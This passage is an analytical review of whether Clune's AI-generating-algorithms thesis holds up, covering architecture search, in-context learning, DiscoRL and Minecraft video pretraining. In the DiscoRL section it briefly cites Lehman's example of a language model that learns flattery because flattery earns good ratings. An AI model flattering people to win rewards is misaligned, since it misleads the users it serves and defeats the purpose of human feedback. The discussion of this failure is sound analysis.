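In 2019, the evidence for automated design looked good. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) had evolved a record-setting image classifier. They kept a population of networks, repeatedly copied a good one with a small change, and discarded the oldest. A large version of the resulting classifier correctly labelled 83.9% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Clune thought it reasonable to assume that search would replace designing architectures by hand "in the years and decades to come".

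Google researchers soon applied the same approach to the Transformer. They found the Evolved Transformer (2019) through an evolutionary search over combinations of attention and convolution for machine translation. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the search showed that a network with parallel convolution and attention paths could do better than attention alone. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) calls this work the pioneering use of architecture search on Transformers.

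The search required up to $150,000 and 200 of Google's specialised chips because it trained every candidate from scratch. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes a much cheaper method. It puts all the options into one large network, gives each an adjustable weight, and uses gradient descent to find the most useful ones. A run cost about $1,250 on eight graphics processors, and in three of four runs the resulting network did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer.

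It is less clear how much credit the search algorithms deserve. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* also cites work on image networks in which random choices from a well-designed set of options beat the results of evolutionary search. In such cases, much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the options.

Two later Google projects came closer to current language models. In *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues searched for better Transformers for language modelling and found two simple changes. One squares the output of ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a short convolution after the network computes its queries, keys and values. They reported that, at 500 million parameters, the new design needed about a quarter of the training computation to match an ordinary Transformer. Xiangning Chen and colleagues (2023)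 searched over short programs and found an optimizer, Lion. It saves memory by keeping one running average for each weight, where the widely used Adam keeps two, and it uses only the sign of the resulting update. The search started from a program for AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the researchers simplified the result by hand.

Developers have adopted some of these discoveries but have kept the hand-designed Transformer. NVIDIA used the squared activation in its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 in 2024, and MosaicML trained its 7-billion-parameter MPT model with Lion in 2023. Olmo 3's activation function, SwiGLU, includes a curve named Swish that Google researchers found in 2017 by an automated search over simple formulas, although others had independently proposed the same curve. Noam Shazeer of Google, who introduced SwiGLU in 2020, had no explanation for why it worked.

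Researchers have also kept replacing one hand-designed part with another. The main recent challenger to the optimizer AdamW is Muon, which was also designed by hand. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on two models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. The smaller model mixes attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running state along the text, and it trained better when AdamW still handled the convolution weights in those layers. Clune thought this kind of interaction between parts would make the manual path so hard, but the researchers found a workable combination by testing the alternatives.

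Since 2025, language models have begun to run the searches themselves. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with traditional architecture search, which chooses from a fixed list of operations. A language model can propose an operation that is not on anybody's list and write the code for it. (AI agents that write training code raise wider questions, but their record on architectures belongs here.)

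Two of these projects looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention keeps a memory $S_t$ of fixed size instead, and its cost grows only in proportion to the length. DeltaNet, a hand-designed version, updates the memory at each token by

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

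Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly DeltaNet writes to the memory. The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the memory already returns for that key, so DeltaNet writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. The network then reads the memory by multiplying it by the token's query. A designer can change what the memory stores, what it forgets and how the network reads it, so there are many possible designs to search.

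Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system that proposes designs, tests them and analyses the results to inform the next round. It ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues rate as state of the art. The best improved on DeltaNet nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a well-known hand-designed alternative, did. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of AI researchers with backgrounds in different disciplines. They keep private research histories but share experimental evidence, and an adaptive scheme decides which of them experiments next. The team searched using models with 150 million parameters. Its best design, enlarged to 1.3 billion parameters, beat a strong rival, GDN2, on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval.

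These results support Clune's expectation better than anything from the years in between, but the models are small. The largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the enlarged design. No frontier model is publicly known to use an architecture from either project, although leading companies reveal too little about their models to rule it out. Developers do want better linear attention. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) used a hand-designed relative of DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers.

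Cost helps explain why search has not replaced hand design. Clune answered this objection by pointing out that training deep networks was also expensive in 2010 and later became routine. But developers have used cheaper computation to train larger models, so testing a new architecture at full size is still expensive. If each of the 1,773 experiments had cost as much as training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the total would have been about $4.9 billion. Researchers therefore search with small models and hope that the best architectures stay ahead at larger sizes. The results of scaling from 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters are encouraging, but they leave most of the range up to frontier size untested.

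In 2019, networks found by architecture search led the best-known image benchmark, but seven years later no leading language model is known to have an architecture found this way. This is evidence against the idea that architecture search would quickly replace hand design. It is much weaker evidence against Clune's forecast, which allowed for decades, especially since searches run by AI are now producing good designs at small scale.

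### Whether a few basic principles are enough

Search was also less necessary than Clune expected because the successful architecture turned out to be simple. He pointed out that brains consist of many different modules wired together in a particular way, and thought designing anything so complex by hand would be daunting. The Transformer, however, is a stack of nearly identical blocks. If a Transformer, one loss function and a great deal of computation are enough for general AI, people may never need to design the complicated architecture he had in mind.

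Olmo 3 suggests that this formula leaves something out. Its architecture and pretraining settings are largely the same as those of Olmo 2. Yet on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 assistant scored 4.6% and the corresponding Olmo 3.1 reasoning model scored 80.6%. Most of a gain like this seems to come from training on worked solutions, since a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 69.6% on the same test after this supervised fine-tuning and 73.2% after preference training and reinforcement learning.

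Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so one loss can teach a model a lot with the right data. But other models, including DeepSeek's R1, wrote the solutions in the fine-tuning data, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered them with rules and automatic tests. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generating and filtering synthetic data for the later training of the Olmo 3 models took about 4.9 million processor-hours. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 million, although on newer chips. The learning method is simple, but much of the complexity has moved into the data. That fits Clune's view that finding the right training data and environments would be the hardest part.

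Clune says a system that learns everything from a few basic principles would look more like an AI-GA, which leaves two ways to classify a language model.

On one reading, language models are a success of the manual path. People found the Transformer, the loss and the optimizer, then improved each one in the usual way, by publishing one improvement at a time. This is true even though the parts are few. This reading fits the clause better, because Clune required everything to be learned, and people designed Olmo 3's learning machinery.

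If a few designed parts were enough, a critic who adopts this reading must concede that learning produced nearly everything else. Nobody programmed grammar, translation or arithmetic into the model, and nobody had to combine a hand-built planner with a hand-built theory of mind. The critic must therefore accept another large advance for Clune's historical trend, in which learned solutions replace hand-designed ones, and can dispute only whether that trend will extend to the learning machinery. The path that succeeded also looks different from the one Clune warned about. The technical report on Olmo 3 has 67 authors, a large team for a scientific paper but far smaller than the Apollo program's.

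On the other reading, language models are an early success for AI-GAs because a few general learning principles produce an enormous range of abilities. Someone persuaded by Clune's comparison with physics could say that the field once seemed to need dozens of separate mechanisms but turned out to need only a handful.

This reading leaves the thesis with much less content. Clune called the three pillars "essential for the approach", but people designed Olmo 3's architecture and learning algorithm, and gathered much of its training data from text that other people had written. If Olmo 3 still counts as an AI-GA, the pillars are not essential. The image-recognition networks of 2012 would also count, since they too learned a wide range of features from a simple objective, and the thesis would then describe what most of the field was already doing when Clune proposed it as an alternative. A defender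 also has to treat trillions of tokens of human writing as part of the conditions for learning rather than as human design. That is defensible, since evolution had a whole planet as its environment, but that environment contained no written description of what evolution would produce.

The manual reading fits the models of 2026 better. The clause still matters, because with it a critic can't count the simplicity of language models entirely against Clune. It could also become easier to invoke if AI-run searches begin to supply the architectures and optimizers of leading models, because humans would then choose fewer of the principles.

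### Language models and the bitter lesson

Sutton gave Clune another reason to expect simple learned methods to win. According to *The Bittersweet Lesson*, Sutton observed in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general-purpose methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat specialised solutions that build in human knowledge of a subject. For instance, chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on expert knowledge of the game. Clune relied on this pattern when he counted the ability to use extra computing power in favour of AI-GAs.

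Language models look like an excellent example of Sutton's bitter lesson. The same basic method keeps improving with more computation, and it replaced systems that linguists had helped to build. Patel told Sutton that people have used his essay on the lesson to justify making language models larger. Sutton was not convinced that the lesson applied. He agreed that the models use massive computation but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another method that relied on human knowledge and was eventually surpassed.

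Anna Rogers (2026) describes a "human knowledge loophole" in applying the bitter lesson to language models, and questions whether they succeeded by doing without human knowledge. In a talk on the subject, she recalled the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. The joke concerns knowledge that experts write into a program as rules. A language model needs very little of that for grammar, but it learns from the knowledge that millions of people have put into writing. Its method can therefore fit the bitter lesson even though its data make it a doubtful example.

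Even the method contains some specialised knowledge. To improve Olmo 3's mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues took 7,500 training problems that accompany a standard mathematics benchmark and had a model write 100 similar problems for each, with solutions. In a trial that mixed this material with ordinary web text, the benchmark score rose by 13.2 points. The hand-written checks for mathematics, code and instructions also draw on human knowledge of particular subjects. These additions are small compared with pretraining, but people chose them to produce particular abilities.

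Computing power no longer favours AI-GAs as clearly as Clune thought. Language models, using machinery that people had designed, were first to find a use for very large amounts of it, which removes some of the support for his forecast that AI-GAs would get ahead. The forecast could regain that support if Sutton's doubt proves justified, either because human text runs short or because learning from experience turns out to be much more effective. Language models might then be superseded, as HOG and SIFT were in Clune's history of computer vision.

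## Whether learning from the prompt counts as meta-learning

People designed the optimizer and the reinforcement-learning rule that train a language model, but the trained model can also learn. If a prompt lists the French words "maison" and "chat" with their English translations, then ends with "chien", the model will continue with "dog". This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. In March 2023 Clune called GPT "an amazing meta-learner" and said this was one of the great surprises of the GPT models. If he is right, pretraining has already achieved part of his second pillar, learning the learning algorithm.

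The comparison goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper uses "meta-learning" for the whole arrangement of outer and inner loops and "in-context learning" for the inner loop alone. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose with model size when the prompt contained only an instruction, but they rose faster when it also contained examples, so larger models were better at using the examples.

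### The two objectives side by side

The outer loop of meta-learning looks for shared knowledge $\varphi$ from which a learner does well on a task after studying it briefly:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_T(\varphi),\, X_T^{\text{test}}\big)\Big]$$

If $\varphi$ now stands for a language model's weights, and $h_{\varphi}(x_{<j})$ for the activations (the temporary numbers that the network computes while reading the text before token $j$), the next-token objective becomes

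$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_{j}\log \pi_{\varphi}\big(x_j \mid h_{\varphi}(x_{<j})\big)\Big]$$

The parts correspond as follows.

| Meta-learning | Language model |
|---|---|
| Outer loop | Pretraining |
| Shared knowledge $\varphi$ | The weights |
| A task $T$ | A document or prompt |
| Training examples for the task | The text so far |
| Inner loop | Reading that text |
| The learner after studying, $\theta_T(\varphi)$ | The activations $h_{\varphi}(x_{<j})$ |
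| Test example | The next token |

Pretraining rewards in-context learning because a model can predict some tokens only from earlier text. Suppose a new novel introduces a character named Orsolya Venn in its first chapter. A model training on that novel for the first time cannot have the name stored in its weights, so it can predict the name in the second chapter only by using the first.

Pretraining matches meta-learning less closely in two places. Meta-learning usually scores a learner only after it has studied the task, whereas pretraining also scores predictions of a document's opening words, when the model has nothing to learn from yet. This difference is small, since predicting an opening word is just a test with no training examples. The more serious difference is that the model can predict many tokens without learning anything from the text. For example, it can complete "The capital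 of France is" from its weights alone. The next-token loss combines recall and learning in one number, so we can't tell from a falling loss how much of the improvement comes from better learning.

### Small Transformers that learn linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, removed recall from the problem by leaving out text. Each of their prompts used a hidden list $w$ of 20 random numbers. The prompt gave some inputs $x_i$, also lists of 20 random numbers, each followed by the output $f(x_i)=w^{\top}x_i$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A small Transformer had to predict the output for the next input. Training minimized

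$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_{\varphi}(P^i)-f(x_{i+1})\big)^2\right]$$

where $P^i$ is the prompt up to and including the input $x_{i+1}$, and $M_{\varphi}(P^i)$ is the network's prediction. This is the meta-learning objective in next-token form, since each prompt is a new task and every position is a test.

With 20 examples, a prompt contains just enough information to work out $w$ exactly, and least squares, the best standard method for this problem, makes no error. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, the Transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memory cannot explain this accuracy, because using the best match among the 32 million hidden lists in the training data would have left an error of about 0.2. A network that Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 different lists also did about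 as well on new ones.

They trained other networks on harder families of functions. On functions where only three of the 20 numbers in $w$ mattered, a Transformer beat least squares and roughly matched Lasso, a method designed for such cases. Another Transformer, given 100 examples from a decision tree, learned the tree better than standard tree-learning algorithms did.

Garg and colleagues deliberately set up meta-learning on a small scale, training a network of 9.5 million parameters so that it had to learn from each prompt. Their result shows that gradient descent can put a good learning algorithm into a Transformer's weights, but it doesn't show whether training on ordinary text does so.

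### How the computation resembles gradient descent

Attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, which gives one idea of what such an algorithm might be. Take examples with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$, and a linear model $W$ that starts at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

$$W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i^{\top},\qquad\text{so the prediction for a new input is}\qquad W x_{\text{new}}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\big(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{new}}\big)$$

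Linear attention also computes the sum on the right if each example's key is its input, its value is its output, and the query is the new input. If one example has input 1 and output 2, the other has input 2 and output 4, and the learning rate is 0.4, the update gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, which predicts 6 for an input of 3. Attention makes the same prediction without computing $W$, because $0.2 \times (2\times 3 + 4\times 6)$ is also 6.

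von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out this correspondence and then checked whether training finds it. They trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression tasks, each with ten examples. Its loss was the same as that of one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate, and its weights matched the ones they had derived by hand, apart from differences that do not affect the output. Networks with more layers behaved like several steps, with a learned correction that made them better than plain gradient descent.

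It is less clear what happens in a real language model. The experiment left out the softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns match scores into weights adding up to one, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of a complex process. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that Transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses information about how the slope changes and needs fewer steps. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues found that when GPT models performed real language tasks, learning from examples in the prompt resembled fine-tuning on them in several respects, but this resemblance in behaviour is weaker evidence than the matching weights in the small network.

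Which of these algorithms a Transformer uses matters little for the second pillar. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner algorithm can differ from the one that trained the network in its learning rate, its way of updating and its built-in assumptions. People chose the training algorithm, but that choice does not determine what the inner one is like.

### Which properties of the data produce the ability

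GPT-3's developers did not give it a curriculum of small learning problems, but Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that natural text already resembles one. Words come in bursts, so a rare name may appear many times in one article and then not again for a million words. Most words are rare, and many change meaning with context.

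To test this, Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence gave a Transformer eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorizing labels. The test sequences used two characters absent from training, with four examples of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the network had to rely on the examples in the sequence to label the ninth image.

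Networks learned from the sequence when the training data both contained many different characters and came in bursts, with the character in question appearing three times among the eight examples. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning. So did giving characters several possible labels or more varied handwriting, because both made memorization harder. In most of these experiments, networks that became better at learning from the sequence became worse at remembering the labels from training. A single network could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found among words in natural languages.

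The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn in context from the same data. The ability therefore depended both on attention, which people had designed, and on patterns in the data that nobody had arranged for this purpose. This makes it hard to credit either design or learning alone.

### Recognizing a known task or learning a new one

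A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still doubt that language models learn much from a prompt. A model that has read millions of film reviews can already tell praise from complaint, so three reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" in a prompt may only indicate which familiar task to perform. GPT-3's scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, are consistent with this. It scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so most of its performance came from something other than the examples.

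Tests with deliberately wrong examples are better evidence for the objection. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) reports Min and colleagues' finding that, on certain text tasks, replacing the labels in the examples with random ones hardly affects performance. If the model were learning the task from those labels, random labels should mislead it. But the same paper cites work in which language models picked up patterns between inputs and outputs in domains far from their training.

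*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) applies a stricter test, which counts in-context learning as "true" only if the model succeeds on a task that was not in its pretraining. The networks of Garg and colleagues pass, because none of the hidden lists used in training would have worked well enough on the new tasks. The test is harder to apply to language models because nobody can list every task in trillions of tokens. Random numerical functions avoid this problem, because a freshly drawn function is very unlikely to appear in any document.

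According to *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 matched or slightly beat a standard Bayesian method at learning linear functions from a prompt. When the prompt contained several such problems in a row, GPT-3 also learned the later ones better, apparently because the earlier ones had shown it what kind of function to expect. This is a form of meta-learning within a single prompt.

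Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew random functions of one to four inputs, some smooth and some jagged, and gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples of each. They compared the models' errors with those of two other methods. Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method, was given the smoothness of the functions, which made it a demanding standard. A nearest-neighbour rule repeated the output of the most similar input seen so far. The models' errors were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule and, with enough examples, generally approached those of the Gaussian process. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

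Neither copying nor recognizing a stored function can produce this result. The models may still have recognized the task as regression, which is common in their training data. *From Frege to chatGPT* makes a similar point about another experiment, in which a problem was new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one. Such familiarity does not disqualify in-context learning as meta-learning, because meta-learning, as Clune describes it, also uses related tasks, and their resemblance makes fast learning possible.

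Language models both recognize tasks they already know and learn new ones from the prompt, and the balance depends on the task. The random-label finding suggests that they rely mostly on recognition for familiar language tasks, whereas they have to learn new numerical functions. Nobody has a good measure of the overall proportions. Hoppmann and Scholz write that, without precise definitions and metrics, it remains hard to say how far the abilities of large models are genuine meta-learning.

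### Learning with fixed weights

Clune's second pillar includes recurrent networks that learn with fixed weights, so his definition of learning rules out another objection, that a system whose weights never change has not learned anything. Anyone who counts those networks as learners has to count a Transformer that does the same. Clune found such networks appealing partly because training them might produce an inner algorithm better than any people had invented.

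The objection is stronger against what Clune hoped the pillar would achieve. He wanted learners that could keep acquiring skills without losing old ones, and much of his work addressed this problem. In one project, he and his colleagues trained networks in which each connection had a fixed part and a part that changed with experience. In another, called ANML, some neurons controlled how much other parts of the network could learn, and the system learned 600 tasks in sequence, with more than 9,000 weight updates.

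A language model's in-context learning does not accumulate like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares it to long-term memory loss, because the model loses whatever it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. An agent can save notes and read them later, but it has to learn from them again each time, and they take up room in the prompt. For lasting improvement, developers still have to update the weights, using optimizers designed by people.

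### An ability that nobody designed

The remaining objection is that if in-context learning was an accident, it seems odd to count it as a success for a research programme. Chan and colleagues write that earlier researchers had built training schemes to encourage this kind of learning, but that neither the Transformer nor the next-token loss was designed for it.

Clune's second pillar is that people should not have to design learning algorithms by hand, and nobody hand-designed the way large language models learn from the prompt. Nobody planned for this ability to emerge from training, but evolution, Clune's main example of an outer loop, had no plan either. The lack of a plan is therefore no reason to deny that in-context learning counts as meta-learning in his sense.

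In-context learning is good evidence that an outer loop can produce a capable learner at very large scale, as Clune's essay suggested. It is much weaker evidence that researchers should set out to do this, because the manual path produced such a learner as a by-product of predicting text. Someone who believed only that bigger networks and more text would keep helping could have built one without the meta-learning pillar. Clune's surprise suggests that he did not foresee this outcome either. Even in March 2023, he thought that systems that had to explore and solve new problems would probably benefit from more advanced meta-learning than training on human data provides.

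People can at least shape in-context learning on purpose. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, Qwen-3 models seemed biased toward jagged functions, although part of this apparent bias came from the method of measurement. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on smooth functions, the models' predictions fitted smooth functions better. This training was an outer loop that changed the assumptions behind the models' in-context learning. It is closer to deliberate meta-learning than pretraining is, but people still chose the functions and the training method.

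### DiscoRL and the discovery of a learning rule

Deliberate meta-learning has also advanced since 2019, most clearly in reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues presented an early attempt to learn an update rule from data. They called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can still expect.

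Five years later, a Google DeepMind team reported a much stronger system in the journal *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoRL*, describe how it works. An agent playing a game has to turn its experience into changes to its weights. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write down a formula, the loss, that determines those changes. In DiscoRL a second neural network, the meta-network, computes the loss instead. If $\theta$ stands for an agent's weights, $\varphi$ for the meta-network's weights and $\alpha$ for the size of a step, a single update and the goal of the search are roughly

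$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}L_{\varphi}(\theta),\qquad \max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{env}}\big[J\big(\theta'(\varphi)\big)\big]$$

where $J$ is the reward that the updated agent earns, averaged over many environments. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first rule is useless. Hundreds of agents then train in parallel, each in its own environment, and all of them use the same rule. The system estimates how a small change in $\varphi$ would have altered the agents' updates, and how those altered updates would have affected their rewards. Multiplying the two effects gives a meta-gradient, which indicates how to improve the rule. After many rounds the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

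The agents also produce extra predictions to which the researchers assign no meaning, and the meta-network must learn how to use them. After training, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, or moments when the agent would be unsure what to do. People had not specified either as a prediction target, so the search found part of the content of the rule as well as its settings.

Unlike in-context learning, DiscoRL produces a rule for changing weights. The independent summary *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) notes that DiscoRL does not aim at fast adaptation to new tasks, the usual goal of meta-learning in this field. DiscoRL is therefore a more direct test than in-context learning of whether a machine can replace the learning rules that people write.

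The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on those games, according to the same summary, and beat the earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of results, on a scale where random play conventionally counts as 0 and a human player as 1. The transfer tests matter more, because a rule could do well on the games used for the search and suit only them. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues used Disco57 without changes to train agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of quite different games. They then added both collections to the search, which produced a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them. Searching with more environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules.

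Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on tasks in which two or more agents learn together, and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed method. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. On a navigation task, the Disco103 team improved by 1.066 points after short training. But when paired with its original, untrained partner, the trained agent did slightly worse than an untrained one, which its teammate had been making up for. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO by a small margin. A learning rule discovered with single agents can therefore work in multi-agent tasks, but not reliably.

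### Lehman on the limits of DiscoRL

Joel Lehman, who has worked with Clune on open-ended algorithms, welcomed the DiscoRL result in a published commentary and described what it still leaves to people. He thought the main advance was a better space of possible rules to search, wide enough to contain new ideas but restricted and smooth enough for the search to make progress. People designed that space, and reaching a radically different conception of reinforcement learning, which lies outside it, would take new human insight.

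Lehman also noted that some of the hardest problems in reinforcement learning have nothing to do with the update rule. An agent maximizes whatever reward it gets, and nobody knows how to write robust rewards for complicated real tasks. His example is a language model that flatters people because flattery earns good ratings. A better update rule would not fix this, and might only make the model learn flattery faster.

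His biggest doubt was about the meta-gradient, which improves a single rule through many small steps, whereas human researchers explore many different ideas at once. He thought small steps alone were unlikely to lead to boundless innovation. He mentioned evolutionary search and language models that write code as alternatives, and said the consensus seemed to favour the latter.

DiscoRL therefore gives the second pillar limited support. Starting from random weights, an algorithm found a learning rule that beat those designed by experts, which goes well beyond the small problems of 2019. But people chose the environments, the reward, the structure of the meta-network and the method for training it. Lehman did not think this had reached the point where AI improves itself without human guidance, and he said Oh and colleagues did not claim it had. He did think AI would probably take a growing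 part in designing learning algorithms.

### Ways of learning a learning algorithm

Researchers usually compare a learned algorithm with hand-designed ones, which does not show which method of learning it works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods directly, using them to learn replacements for several parts of reinforcement learning, including the optimizer, the whole policy update, and the penalty that limits how much an agent changes its behaviour at once.

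The basic method represents the algorithm as a neural network and improves it with either meta-gradients or evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that work. Goldie and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate the first, hoping the copy would work better in new environments, and tried to convert the network into a readable formula. Finally, they used OpenAI's o3-mini to propose algorithms as code, starting from a hand-designed one and giving the model the results of its earlier proposals before each new one.

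The language model found effective algorithms in few trials if it started from a good one. Goldie and colleagues describe such searches as testing tens of candidates, whereas the evolutionary search that found the Lion optimizer tested 30,000 in a single run. Training a second network to imitate the first sometimes improved performance and required no further experience in the environments. Readable formulas worked poorly for algorithms that take many inputs or keep a memory between steps. Goldie and colleagues recommend using a language model in many such searches.

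The need for a good starting point matters to the thesis because it means that much of the credit for the result belongs to whoever wrote the original design. DiscoRL began with a random rule, whereas the language model began with a human design and improved it. The method also connects the two kinds of meta-learning. o3-mini improved its proposals by reading about earlier attempts in its prompt, so in-context learning served as the outer loop.

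### Whether frontier models use learned rules

No developer has publicly reported training a frontier language model with a meta-learned rule, though the leading companies disclose too little to exclude the possibility. The nearest known case is MosaicML's MPT, a much smaller model trained with Lion, an optimizer partly finished by hand.

The amount of computation required is one likely reason, as it is for architecture search. Clune listed computing power and memory as major hurdles for meta-learning, which often has to trace effects back through the entire learning process. Goldie and colleagues note that some experiments have needed thousands of months of processor time.

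Researchers would therefore have to discover a rule with small models and then use it on large ones. DiscoRL gives some reason to think this could work, since its rules also trained agents with far more parameters and data than the agents used in the search. But those agents played games, and a rule that suits them may not suit a language model, which has far more options at every step. The trained weights of Disco103 are freely available, so researchers outside the large companies could adapt it to a small language model and compare it with GRPO. If it clearly beat GRPO, that would be better evidence for the second pillar than any further demonstration of in-context learning, because the learned rule would replace one that people now write by hand.

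## Whether human data is a speed-up or a limit

People designed the rules by which language models learn and wrote much of the text that the models learn from. In March 2023, Clune described an optional fourth pillar that he had recently added to the other three, which was pretraining on human data to speed up the whole process. He said that an AI-GA that never trained on human data would probably take a long time but might produce an intelligence much less like ours, which would be useful to anyone studying the range of possible minds. In his view, someone who first wants a single very capable system should start from human data.

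Others think that human data gives a system a head start but also limits how far it can go. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that a system trained to imitate people will not get far beyond them, and that learning from experience has to take over.

### What the fourth pillar changes

In 2019, Clune had already allowed for an environment generator with internet access. The fourth pillar goes further because the learner itself now imitates people. Clune added this pillar after GPT-3 had shown how well pretraining works, so the amended thesis can't be credited with predicting that success.

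Clune is right that the new pillar is separate from the others in principle, since one can imagine an AI-GA with or without human data. In existing systems, they are much harder to separate. If in-context learning depends on patterns in natural language, as Chan and colleagues' experiments suggest, human text supplied a huge range of small learning problems as well as facts. Clune had assigned that work to the second and third pillars. An AI-GA without human text would need another source of those problems.

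### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

Clune's own team ran one of the clearest tests of what human data adds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players start with nothing and gather materials to make better and better tools. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and chose an action 20 times a second.

These controls make the game very hard to learn by trial and error. Collecting one log, usually the first step, takes about 60 attack actions in a row while facing a tree. An agent that attacked at random half of the time would have a $(1/2)^{60}$ chance of doing this on a given try, or about one in a billion billion. It would almost certainly never get a reward to learn from.

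The internet has plenty of videos of people playing Minecraft, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. The team got around this in four steps.

1. It paid people to play and recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. The best version used 1,962 hours of this play.
2. It trained a network to work out the action at each moment of a video. This action labeller could look at later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the job much easier. If the character rises into the air in the next frame, the player probably pressed jump. On play that it had not trained on, the labeller got 90.6% of keypresses right.
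3. It collected about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered this down to about 70,000 hours of clean footage, and ran the labeller over it. A second network, with half a billion parameters, then learned to predict each action from the past alone.
4. It applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The third step is the counterpart of pretraining a language model. If $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action that the labeller assigned to it, training minimizes

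$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log \pi_{\theta}\big(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t\big)$$

which is the next-token loss with actions in place of tokens. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The resulting agent could chop trees and occasionally make a crafting table, but it was a poor player. It made 0.19 tables an hour, whereas the paid players made 5.44.

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model, but only from the right starting point. The goal was to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, and the table shows the result of each version of the experiment.

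| Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; the agent never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of online video | The agent mined iron ore and built furnaces, but never smelted iron |
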